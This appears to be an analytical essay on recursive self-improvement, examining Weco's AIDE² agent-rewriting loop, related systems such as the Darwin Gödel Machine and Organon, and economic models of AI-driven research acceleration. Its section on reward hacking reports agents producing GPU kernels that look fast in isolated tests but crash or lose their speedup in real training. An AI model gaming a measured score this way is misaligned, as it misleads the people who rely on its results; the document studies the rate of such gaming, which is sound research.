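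Weco also ran the evaluation. All five researchers work there, and two lead the company, whose platform runs research agents for engineers, according to the description of Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. Their human-engineered baseline is Weco's own production agent, the result of two years' work. It outscored six other agents on FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, but the differences between the top scores were small relative to the noise. The comparison left out the agent that FML-Bench's creators had introduced with the benchmark.

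### How AIDE² grades an agent

The inner loop is an ordinary research agent. It receives a working program and a metric, and edits the program to improve the metric. The starting version, AIDE₀, drafts new approaches, debugs programs that crash and refines the program with the highest score so far. After each attempt, it receives a public score. When the agent uses up its budget for the task, it submits one program, which AIDE² scores on private data the agent has never seen.

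An agent's grade is its average private score. If $p_t$ is the private score of the program it hands in on task *t*, then over *T* tasks

$$\text{grade} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}$$

Each task is to train a machine-learning model, find good heuristics for a combinatorial problem, or improve another agent's harness. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the scores.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the incumbent, the version with the highest grade so far. The rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public scores, so a loop that selected on those scores instead of the hidden ones could have accepted many changes that did not carry over to new data.

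Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers the model's tokens and the cost of running its programs. The outer agent uses Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agents all use Gemini 3 Flash. A higher grade therefore cannot come from a stronger model or a larger budget.

The outer agent stays fixed as well. Weco's human-engineered agent does all the rewriting in the main run, while the improved agents only do the test tasks. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. But an improved agent does the rewriting only in a separate experiment, the ignition test.

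### Seven acceptances in 99 proposals

| Accepted at step | 2 | 6 | 28 | 39 | 47 | 63 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals since the last acceptance | 2 | 4 | 22 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 22 |

None of the last 14 proposals was accepted. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of 0.011 per acceptance, though the paper shows the individual gains only in a plot. The agent built by Weco's engineers scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about three fifths of the rise only brought the incumbent up to that level. AIDE₀ was a pared-down version of an earlier Weco agent, so some of those gains may have been easy to find.

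Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues treat repeated acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, since a single favourable rewrite could be a one-off. But blind sampling also sets new records repeatedly. If candidates are independent and equally good on average, the *i*th is the best so far with probability 1/*i*. For a starting agent and 99 proposals, the expected number of new records is

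$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2$$

and the chance of seven or more is about 11%. Over three runs of this length, blind sampling would average 12.6 new records, and AIDE² had 13. The comparison is rough because some proposals crashed and received no grade, and the starting agent may have been better or worse than a typical proposal. Still, the number of acceptances gives no reason to think that rewriting the latest incumbent worked better than rewriting AIDE₀ 99 times would have. Srikanth and colleagues report no run of that kind.

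### How noise can admit a false improvement

The same agent's grade can vary from run to run because its search and the scoring of its programs can both vary. Srikanth and colleagues describe several rejected rewrites that scored 0.004 to 0.007 below the incumbent as within noise of it. The average gain from an accepted rewrite was not much larger, at 0.011, so some of the seven accepted rewrites may not have been improvements.

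Suppose grading errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the incumbent's grade of 0.750 is accurate. A rewrite with a true score of 0.745 will be graded higher than the incumbent 24% of the time. If it is graded 0.757, it becomes the new incumbent. A later rewrite with a true score of 0.752 would be better than both programs, but it would have only a 24% chance of being accepted. The loop could then reject real improvements and appear to have run out of them.

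In the published algorithm, each version keeps its first grade. Regrading the current best version would reveal a lucky score, but studies of simpler evolutionary algorithms have found mixed results on whether regrading helps overall.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If all 99 rewrites were as good as AIDE₀ and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.007, the highest grade would be about 0.018 above the average. The actual rise was four times as large, and errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 to produce it by themselves. The final grade of 0.778 is still probably somewhat too high, because selection favours versions with lucky grades.

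### Results on other benchmarks

To see whether the gains extended beyond the selection tasks, Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that the run had not used. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench and FML-Bench cover machine learning. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error.

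| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The best evidence that AIDE² found real improvements comes from the two evolved agents, which are numbered by the step at which AIDE² accepted them. Both beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. On the weather task, they arrived at the same kind of change in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

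AIDE₈₅'s advantage over the human-engineered agent is less consistent. AIDE₈₅ was far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline there, since it did no better than AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences between AIDE₈₅ and the human-engineered agent are too small to distinguish from noise.

Between steps 47 and 85, the loop made 38 proposals and accepted two. Over that period, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. AIDE₄₇ scored slightly higher than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, and the two were practically equal on FML-Bench. On these three benchmarks, the agent appears to have levelled off by step 47, although its grade on the selection tasks kept rising. The weather task may have had little room left for improvement, since both evolved agents had found nearly the same solution.

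The new code also worked with other models, though not always as well. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE₈₅, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about as well with either version. Some of the ALE-Bench gain comes from keeping the prompt within the model's context window. In 48 of AIDE₀'s runs at this budget, the prompt outgrew the window and the search ended early.

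### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects by score could favour agents that exploit flaws in scoring. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this using GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. The agents optimised each kernel for speed in an isolated test, and the researchers then inserted it into a program that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speedup in training.

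The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%. Each percentage is out of 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the number of cases fell from 21 to 12. That drop is probably more than chance, but the difference between AIDE₈₅'s 12 cases and the human-engineered agent's 15 could easily be noise. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's summary of an earlier Weco report, reports a similar drop, from 63% to 34%.

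This definition of reward hacking includes honest mistakes as well as exploits, since a kernel can suit the isolated test even if the agent wasn't looking for a loophole. The reward hacking rate would also fall if an agent found fewer speedups. Still, the result suggests that selecting on hidden scores doesn't necessarily make agents more prone to reward hacking.

### What the new agent does when a search stalls

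AIDE₀ always refines its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts can descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ gives each draft one of five strategies, such as a conservative change, an aggressive rewrite or a combination of several methods, and later versions inherit the label. In most steps it chooses a strategy with UCB1, a rule for dividing effort between options that look good and options it has rarely tried. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy *j* with the highest value of

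$$\bar{s}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the strategy's average score, $n_j$ is how often the agent has tried it, and *n* is the total number of attempts. Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 20 attempts and another 0.60 over four. Their values are 1.26 and 1.86, so the agent tries the second, despite its lower average. In 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ instead chooses at random, with a preference for strategies that have produced high scores. It then refines the best program with the chosen label.

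Every five steps, the agent also takes the best program overall and tries to improve it with a different strategy, because refining it further with the same strategy may bring diminishing returns and starting a fresh draft would throw away a good program.

The third change is a shorter memory. AIDE₀ puts the full history of earlier programs and their output into its prompts, whereas AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. If at least 15% of its programs have crashed, AIDE₈₅ also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about a seventh as long as AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and a fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a fixed dollar budget. The extra attempts cannot fully explain AIDE₈₅'s advantage, because it also beat AIDE₀ on FML-Bench, which limits the number of attempts rather than the cost.

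Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which changes matter. At least one has no effect. AIDE₈₅ penalises programs whose scores look like lucky outliers, but the penalty never changes how the programs rank, so the agent picks the same program it would pick without the penalty.

AIDE₈₅ also contains a patch for a grading problem. On one selection task, the private scoring script failed on every test case if any one of them failed, and the patch prevents this. The patch may have raised the agent's grade without improving its research, but it could not have affected the four other benchmarks.

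The rejected rewrites included many well-known search methods. One replaced score-based selection with a tournament judged by a language model, similar to Co-Scientist's, and its grade was 0.090 below the incumbent's. Another increased exploration when progress stalled and graded 0.040 below the incumbent, although AIDE₈₅'s five-step rule has a similar purpose. Each result comes from one implementation under one budget, so a poor grade does not rule out the method.

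### The ignition test

If better research agents are also better at improving research agents, each improvement could speed up the next. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test, in which AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop.

The researchers ran the outer loop three times with AIDE₄₇ proposing the rewrites and three times with the human-engineered agent proposing them. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started from AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve, so only the proposing agent differed. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. The average got close to its final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with the human-engineered agent.

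Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. Three runs per group are too few, because a single lucky or unlucky grade can change the course of a run. If, for example, the final grades of runs with the same outer agent had a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of 0.008, four times the difference they found. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% probability would then take about 16 runs per group, each lasting around four days at the main run's pace.

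The apparent difference in speed is no more certain. One early acceptance can greatly change an average of three runs, and the final grades are uncertain too. If the difference is real, AIDE₄₇ reached roughly the same level sooner and then gained little over the remaining 30 steps.

After step 47, the main run also continued from AIDE₄₇ with the human-engineered agent as the outer agent, and it ended at 0.778. Runs with different outer agents thus finished at about the same grade. The two agents may be equally good at proposing improvements, or something else may have limited all the runs, such as the fixed inner model, the budgets or the selection tasks. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the last possibility, in which a self-rewriting agent slows or stalls once it has learned everything that its fixed test can distinguish. Raising the budgets or adding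 harder tasks, with the same two outer agents, would help separate these explanations.

In the test, AIDE₄₇ produced further accepted rewrites and was not obviously worse at this than the human-engineered agent. The test gives no evidence that the gains compound. According to Noqta, Weco itself wrote that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

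An earlier system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), did let improved agents make the next changes. It started with a coding agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test on coding problems.

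In each of 80 iterations, an agent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The system archives every new agent that can still edit code, whether or not it improved. It tends to pick parents with high scores and few descendants, but any archived agent can be chosen. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed. The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

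One of the comparisons resembles the ignition test. It used a version of the system in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never used their new abilities to modify code. The full system outperformed this version, which is evidence that its agents had become better at improving agents. But the original agent was deliberately simple, while AIDE₄₇ had to compete with an agent that experts had refined for two years. Both results would make sense if a weak agent's ability to improve agents grows quickly at first and then slows, though neither study tested this.

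The full system also outperformed a version that always built on its most recent agent, so keeping an archive helped. AIDE² instead always rewrites the version with the highest grade. Research on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, suggests that this may be a poor choice. Its developers argue that a high test score often fails to predict whether an agent's descendants will keep improving, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agents to modify by estimating how well each agent's whole line of descendants performs.

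Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. That link is weaker for other tasks, since an agent can get better at reviewing papers without getting better at programming. Researchers at Meta and several universities responded with "hyperagents", which can also rewrite the code that generates their modifications. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes tests on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Hyperagents kept improving during 100 iterations, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine and two reduced versions levelled off. This suggests that a fixed improvement step can cause a plateau. However, the original scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand, so it was not a strong baseline. On Polyglot, where its assumption fits, hyperagents and the original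 did about equally well.

### Organon: changing the search during the search

AIDE² needs a full set of test tasks to judge each rewrite, but Organon, a system from Huawei, revises its search while it works on a single problem. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the system up to 100 attempts on each of 21 tasks, including contest problems, GPU kernels and mathematical constructions. After any batch of attempts, the agent can change how it selects parents, combines programs, stores results or instructs the models that write candidates. The official scoring and the number of attempts stay fixed.

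Organon first revised itself after a median of four attempts and made a median of 11 revisions per task. On ten ALE-Bench problems, it averaged 2,479 points, 20.5% more than EvoX, the best of three other evolutionary systems. It won on three of four kernels but lost on two of three mathematical tasks. Its ALE-Bench scores are not comparable with AIDE²'s, because Organon used a different model and started from programs that another agent had written.

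On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least 92 of the 100 available attempts also came after that revision. Even if the quality of each attempt were drawn at random from the same normal distribution, and the starting program were average, 59% of the expected gain over 100 attempts would come after the fourth attempt.

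Several stalls ended after a particular revision:

- In one geometry problem, the record stood for 35 attempts. It improved after Organon began to set the computing time for each extended program according to the time its parent had used.
- In another mathematical task, the record stood for 41 attempts, until the agent gave the candidate writers the code of the strongest other programs.
- In a task about packing circles into a square, the score barely moved for 17 attempts. Organon found that its best programs depended on running time and did not reliably reproduce their best arrangement. It stored the arrangement as numbers, and the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

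An agent that makes 11 revisions in 100 attempts will usually have made one shortly before any new record, so Ahmed and colleagues say the timing does not establish what caused the gains. The circle-packing case is more convincing because the agent identified a specific fault and the revision corrected it.

Organon's revisions can also hinder its search. On one contest problem, a revision had a selection rule backwards and kept the five weakest programs instead of the five strongest. The agent later noticed the error and restored a discarded program, which it eventually developed into the winner. Organon withdrew or reversed revisions on 12 of the 21 tasks. AIDE² tests a rewrite before adopting it, while Organon adopts a revision and then judges it by the results that follow. Organon's approach uses fewer resources but exposes the search to mistakes in the revisions.

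Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once and did not test a version of Organon that kept its initial search fixed. Its advantage over other systems could therefore come from the rest of its design. The comparison also matched systems on the number of candidates but not on cost, and on six tasks Organon could check and repair programs before recording them. Organon started every task from the original agent, so what it learned about searching on one task did not carry over to the next.

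An experiment in which a language model edited its own weights had the same limitation. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model changed some of its weights without training and raised its accuracy on 490 mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This was the best of eight reported sessions, and the model withdrew its edit in five of them. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether a second edit could build on the first.

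## From plateaus in single runs to claims of unlimited self-improvement

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the model's weights stayed fixed, whatever else the system could change. Broadly, Zhang and colleagues inferred from one such run that if a research loop levels off, automated research in general cannot improve itself without limit.

### Three claims about self-improvement

"Unlimited self-improvement" can mean that gains never end, that they accelerate for a time, or that they continue without people. None of these implies either of the others. Blind sampling from a normal distribution produces new records forever without human help, but the records become ever rarer. AI progress could accelerate for two years and then stop, with people directing it throughout.

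The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They ask instead whether AI systems could speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, a "self-sustaining acceleration" that could later end.

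Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also forecast a temporary acceleration. They estimate a chance of about 60% that, once AI could replace every human researcher at an AI company, more than three years of progress would fit into one year. Their model sets a ceiling on how good software can become, so progress in their forecast eventually levels off.

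Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Under this definition, the system must work without people, but progress need not be fast. Anthropic adds that no system can do this yet and that it is not inevitable. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that such a system would exist by the end of 2028.

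Cunningham and colleagues cite that forecast alongside an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The survey and Clark's forecast concern different events, so the gap between them is not necessarily a disagreement.

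METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Two of its researchers, who co-wrote the paper with Cunningham's team, decided not to use the term in a technical sense.

An eventual plateau would refute only the claim that gains never end. Evidence against a temporary acceleration would have to show that progress slows too early for the acceleration to begin or to matter.

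### Why a fixed model matters

The forecasts assume that AI research produces a better model, which then does the next round of research. A run with a fixed model leaves that step out.

Suppose agents using one model can improve AI training software by 10% before they run out of ideas. A laboratory trains a new model with the improved software, and the new model's agents find another 10%. If this continues, every run ends in a plateau, but the software is 6.7 times as good after 20 models. If each model's agents instead found an improvement half as large as the previous model's, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, even though the first model's run would look the same in both cases.

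In the execution-guided search, progress stalled sooner with some models than with others, but that comparison does not show what happens when the search's results are used to build the next model. The search found an algorithm that beat GRPO on a small mathematics model, but the team used GRPO to train the model that wrote research ideas. Training that model with the discovered algorithm would have tested this.

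### What each new model costs

Zhang and colleagues' inference becomes more plausible if the next model takes a lot of computing and time to develop. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) identify two obstacles to progress on a fixed stock of chips: the chips limit how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new model could take months. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, so agents that think faster would still have to wait for experiments.

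Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training. If a new method needs half as much computing for the same result, the same chips can train an equivalent model in half the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, and their main conclusions held.

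This reply assumes that better algorithms help at a fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, let capabilities be

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

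The history may not be a reliable guide, though. Laboratories' compute has grown rapidly, which gave them reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones. More capable AI could also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. None of the runs in earlier sections could include this feedback loop.

Improvements may also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Bloom and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. People had to supply that extra effort, while the forecasts of an AI acceleration depend on AI supplying it.

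### The growth condition

A model by the economist Charles Jones makes it possible to compare these two forces. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort, so that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If effort stays constant and β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves its percentage growth rate.

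Now suppose AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to software quality. Substituting *E* = *kA* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. The table shows the effect, assuming that β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

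| λ | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | × 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | 42 months | 20.2 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. That cannot happen, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling. A λ above 1 would also be surprising if parallel researchers duplicate work, but λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6 would give the same acceleration.

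With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, software quality rises with the fifth power of time, so a plot of *A* would curve upwards. The model therefore allows unlimited improvement even though percentage growth keeps slowing. A flat curve requires something the basic equation leaves out, such as a ceiling or a search that has stopped finding improvements.

### What the condition assumes

The assumption that effort grows in proportion to software quality is a strong one. It fails if research still needs people, or if it needs more experiments than the available chips can run. Davidson and Houlden allow for experiments by making research effort a combination of cognitive labour *L* and experimental compute *C*:

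$$E = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

leaving out constant factors. If compute is fixed and labour grows in proportion to *A*, then growth accelerates only if λα exceeds β. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, α must be above 0.83. At α = 0.7, the same λ and β would produce a slowdown.

This formula still lets extra labour partly make up for missing compute. If research required labour and compute in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing once the existing ones were using all the chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

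AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute. Making one ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient would only double training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part holds it back.

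### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from history. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate $g_A$ while effort grew at rate $g_E$, the two forces must have balanced, so

$$\lambda g_E = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

Eth and Davidson made this comparison using data from several areas of computing, measuring research effort by the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a system with a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that progress would accelerate once AI does the research.

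Davidson and Houlden adjusted such estimates for limits on experiments and for AI becoming smarter. They put $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. That probability follows almost directly from the range, because they spread probability evenly over the logarithm of *r*, which puts 58% of it above 1. Someone who thought the lower end of the range more likely would get a lower probability from the same evidence.

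Any acceleration might also be short. In their model, *r* falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. They guess that software could become between $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ times as efficient before reaching the ceiling, so acceleration would end once it was between 10 and about 460 times as efficient. After that, progress would continue but slow down.

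Their headline forecast depends only partly on acceleration. They estimate that replacing human researchers would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so a constant eightfold speed-up would produce four years' worth of overall progress in one year, even if *r* were exactly 1.

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not trust its exact numbers. The greatest uncertainty is the distance to the ceiling. But the model shows why it matters how much improvement comes before a plateau. Levelling off after a gain of $10^6$ would be compatible with a dramatic change, unlike levelling off after 21%.

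### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort responds to better AI, instead of assuming that it grows in proportion. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research is the ratio of $g_A$ to the growth rate of research effort. They take it to be about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.
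- The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one scale.
- The response of research effort to capabilities is almost unknown.

Each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any productivity benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration.

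Their fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported increases of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold increase over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. People's productivity is also just one input to research, alongside experimental compute.

But the threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold varies considerably depending on which one is used in the formula, with the other values held fixed.

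| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. The recent figure could also be higher than the average over 16 points. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about twice the average, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In its note on the paper, METR likewise says that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming.

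### Measures from inside AI companies

Companies' own data suggest that AI is doing more of their research work. Cunningham and colleagues cite these figures:

- At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
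- At OpenAI, the share of research compute used by models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

None of these measures how fast research is advancing. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and a company may spend more on coding agents because they are cheap or because it expects them to improve. A 100-fold increase can also start from a tiny share. If research effort has grown quickly but algorithms are still improving at the same rate, the return to research has fallen.

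The figures weaken the argument that agents stop being useful after a few generations of revising plans, since a company would then have little reason to give them so much more compute. But people choose the problems, start new runs when old ones stall and combine the results, so the figures support the claim that AI continues to contribute, not that it can make progress without people.

### Agents on open-ended research

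Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed.

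The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate funds for GPUs, and web access. They completed all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers fixed one fault in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

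The tabular-data run shows how a plateau unfolded. The agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no suitable detector existed. AI reviewers rated the paper a "weak reject" in all ten rounds of revision. The agent responded to their criticism by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent, so a lack of funds cannot explain the plateau.

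The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers, so missed faults were not the main problem. But they mixed these criticisms with minor ones, and the agent gave both similar weight. The AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so we don't know whether they could have recognised a good one. In the persona run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five.

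Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did use real data with a natural shift, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after the first trials. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single run, and these did not solve the underlying problems.

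Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had answered the questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the flaws were basic enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. For example, one agent tested a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. The tests did not include the strongest models, and the team plans to try Opus 5 and Fable 5.

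This is evidence against the claim that AI research can already continue without people, at least on questions like these. Its relevance to acceleration is less certain because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, faster AI progress may not require this kind of research. Much of that progress could come from improving measurable quantities such as training cost. Chen and colleagues describe choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem from verifying results, so a better judge would help with verification but not with choosing which question to pursue.

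### Which plateaus bear on λ or β

Estimating β requires a measure on which doubling is meaningful, such as the computation needed to reach a given performance. The scores of DLMA's plans don't qualify, because a plan at 3.99 out of 5 cannot double its score, and nobody knows how much better the research behind a 4.5 would be. A gain of 100 Elo points does not correspond to any known gain in research quality either. Plateaus or rises in these scores therefore provide no evidence about β.

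Training time is a better measure. On the speedrun task, people had made far larger gains than the agents did, so Sonnet and GPT-5 plateaued because of limits in what they could find, not because further gains had become hard for everyone.

METR measured the return to spending more on agents in an experiment on the same kind of task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% increase in speed. The agents' curve came from a single run, though the researchers rechecked its intermediate programs.

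This result is bad news for anyone who hopes to sustain progress by running more inference on the same model. In the growth model, it means that *E* stops rising even as spending on agents increases. But it doesn't test the loop in which research produces a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues likewise point out that if extra inference stops helping, the feedback through cheaper inference disappears but the feedback through better models remains.

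Repeated proposals can lower λ. If a thousand copies of one model suggest the same few ideas, doubling the copies yields much less than twice the progress. The experiments on attractors and on design principles suggest this can happen even with many different candidates. They do not show how much λ would rise if the copies used different models, or if each new model brought ideas its predecessor lacked.

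The ignition test addresses another link, whether a better research agent improves agents faster. Its result was inconclusive, and both agents used fixed models. A more informative test would give successive models the same starting program and budget, record where each levels off and at what cost, and use the improvements each finds to train the next. Steady percentage gains at a constant cost would suggest that progress can sustain itself, while shrinking gains or rising costs would support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

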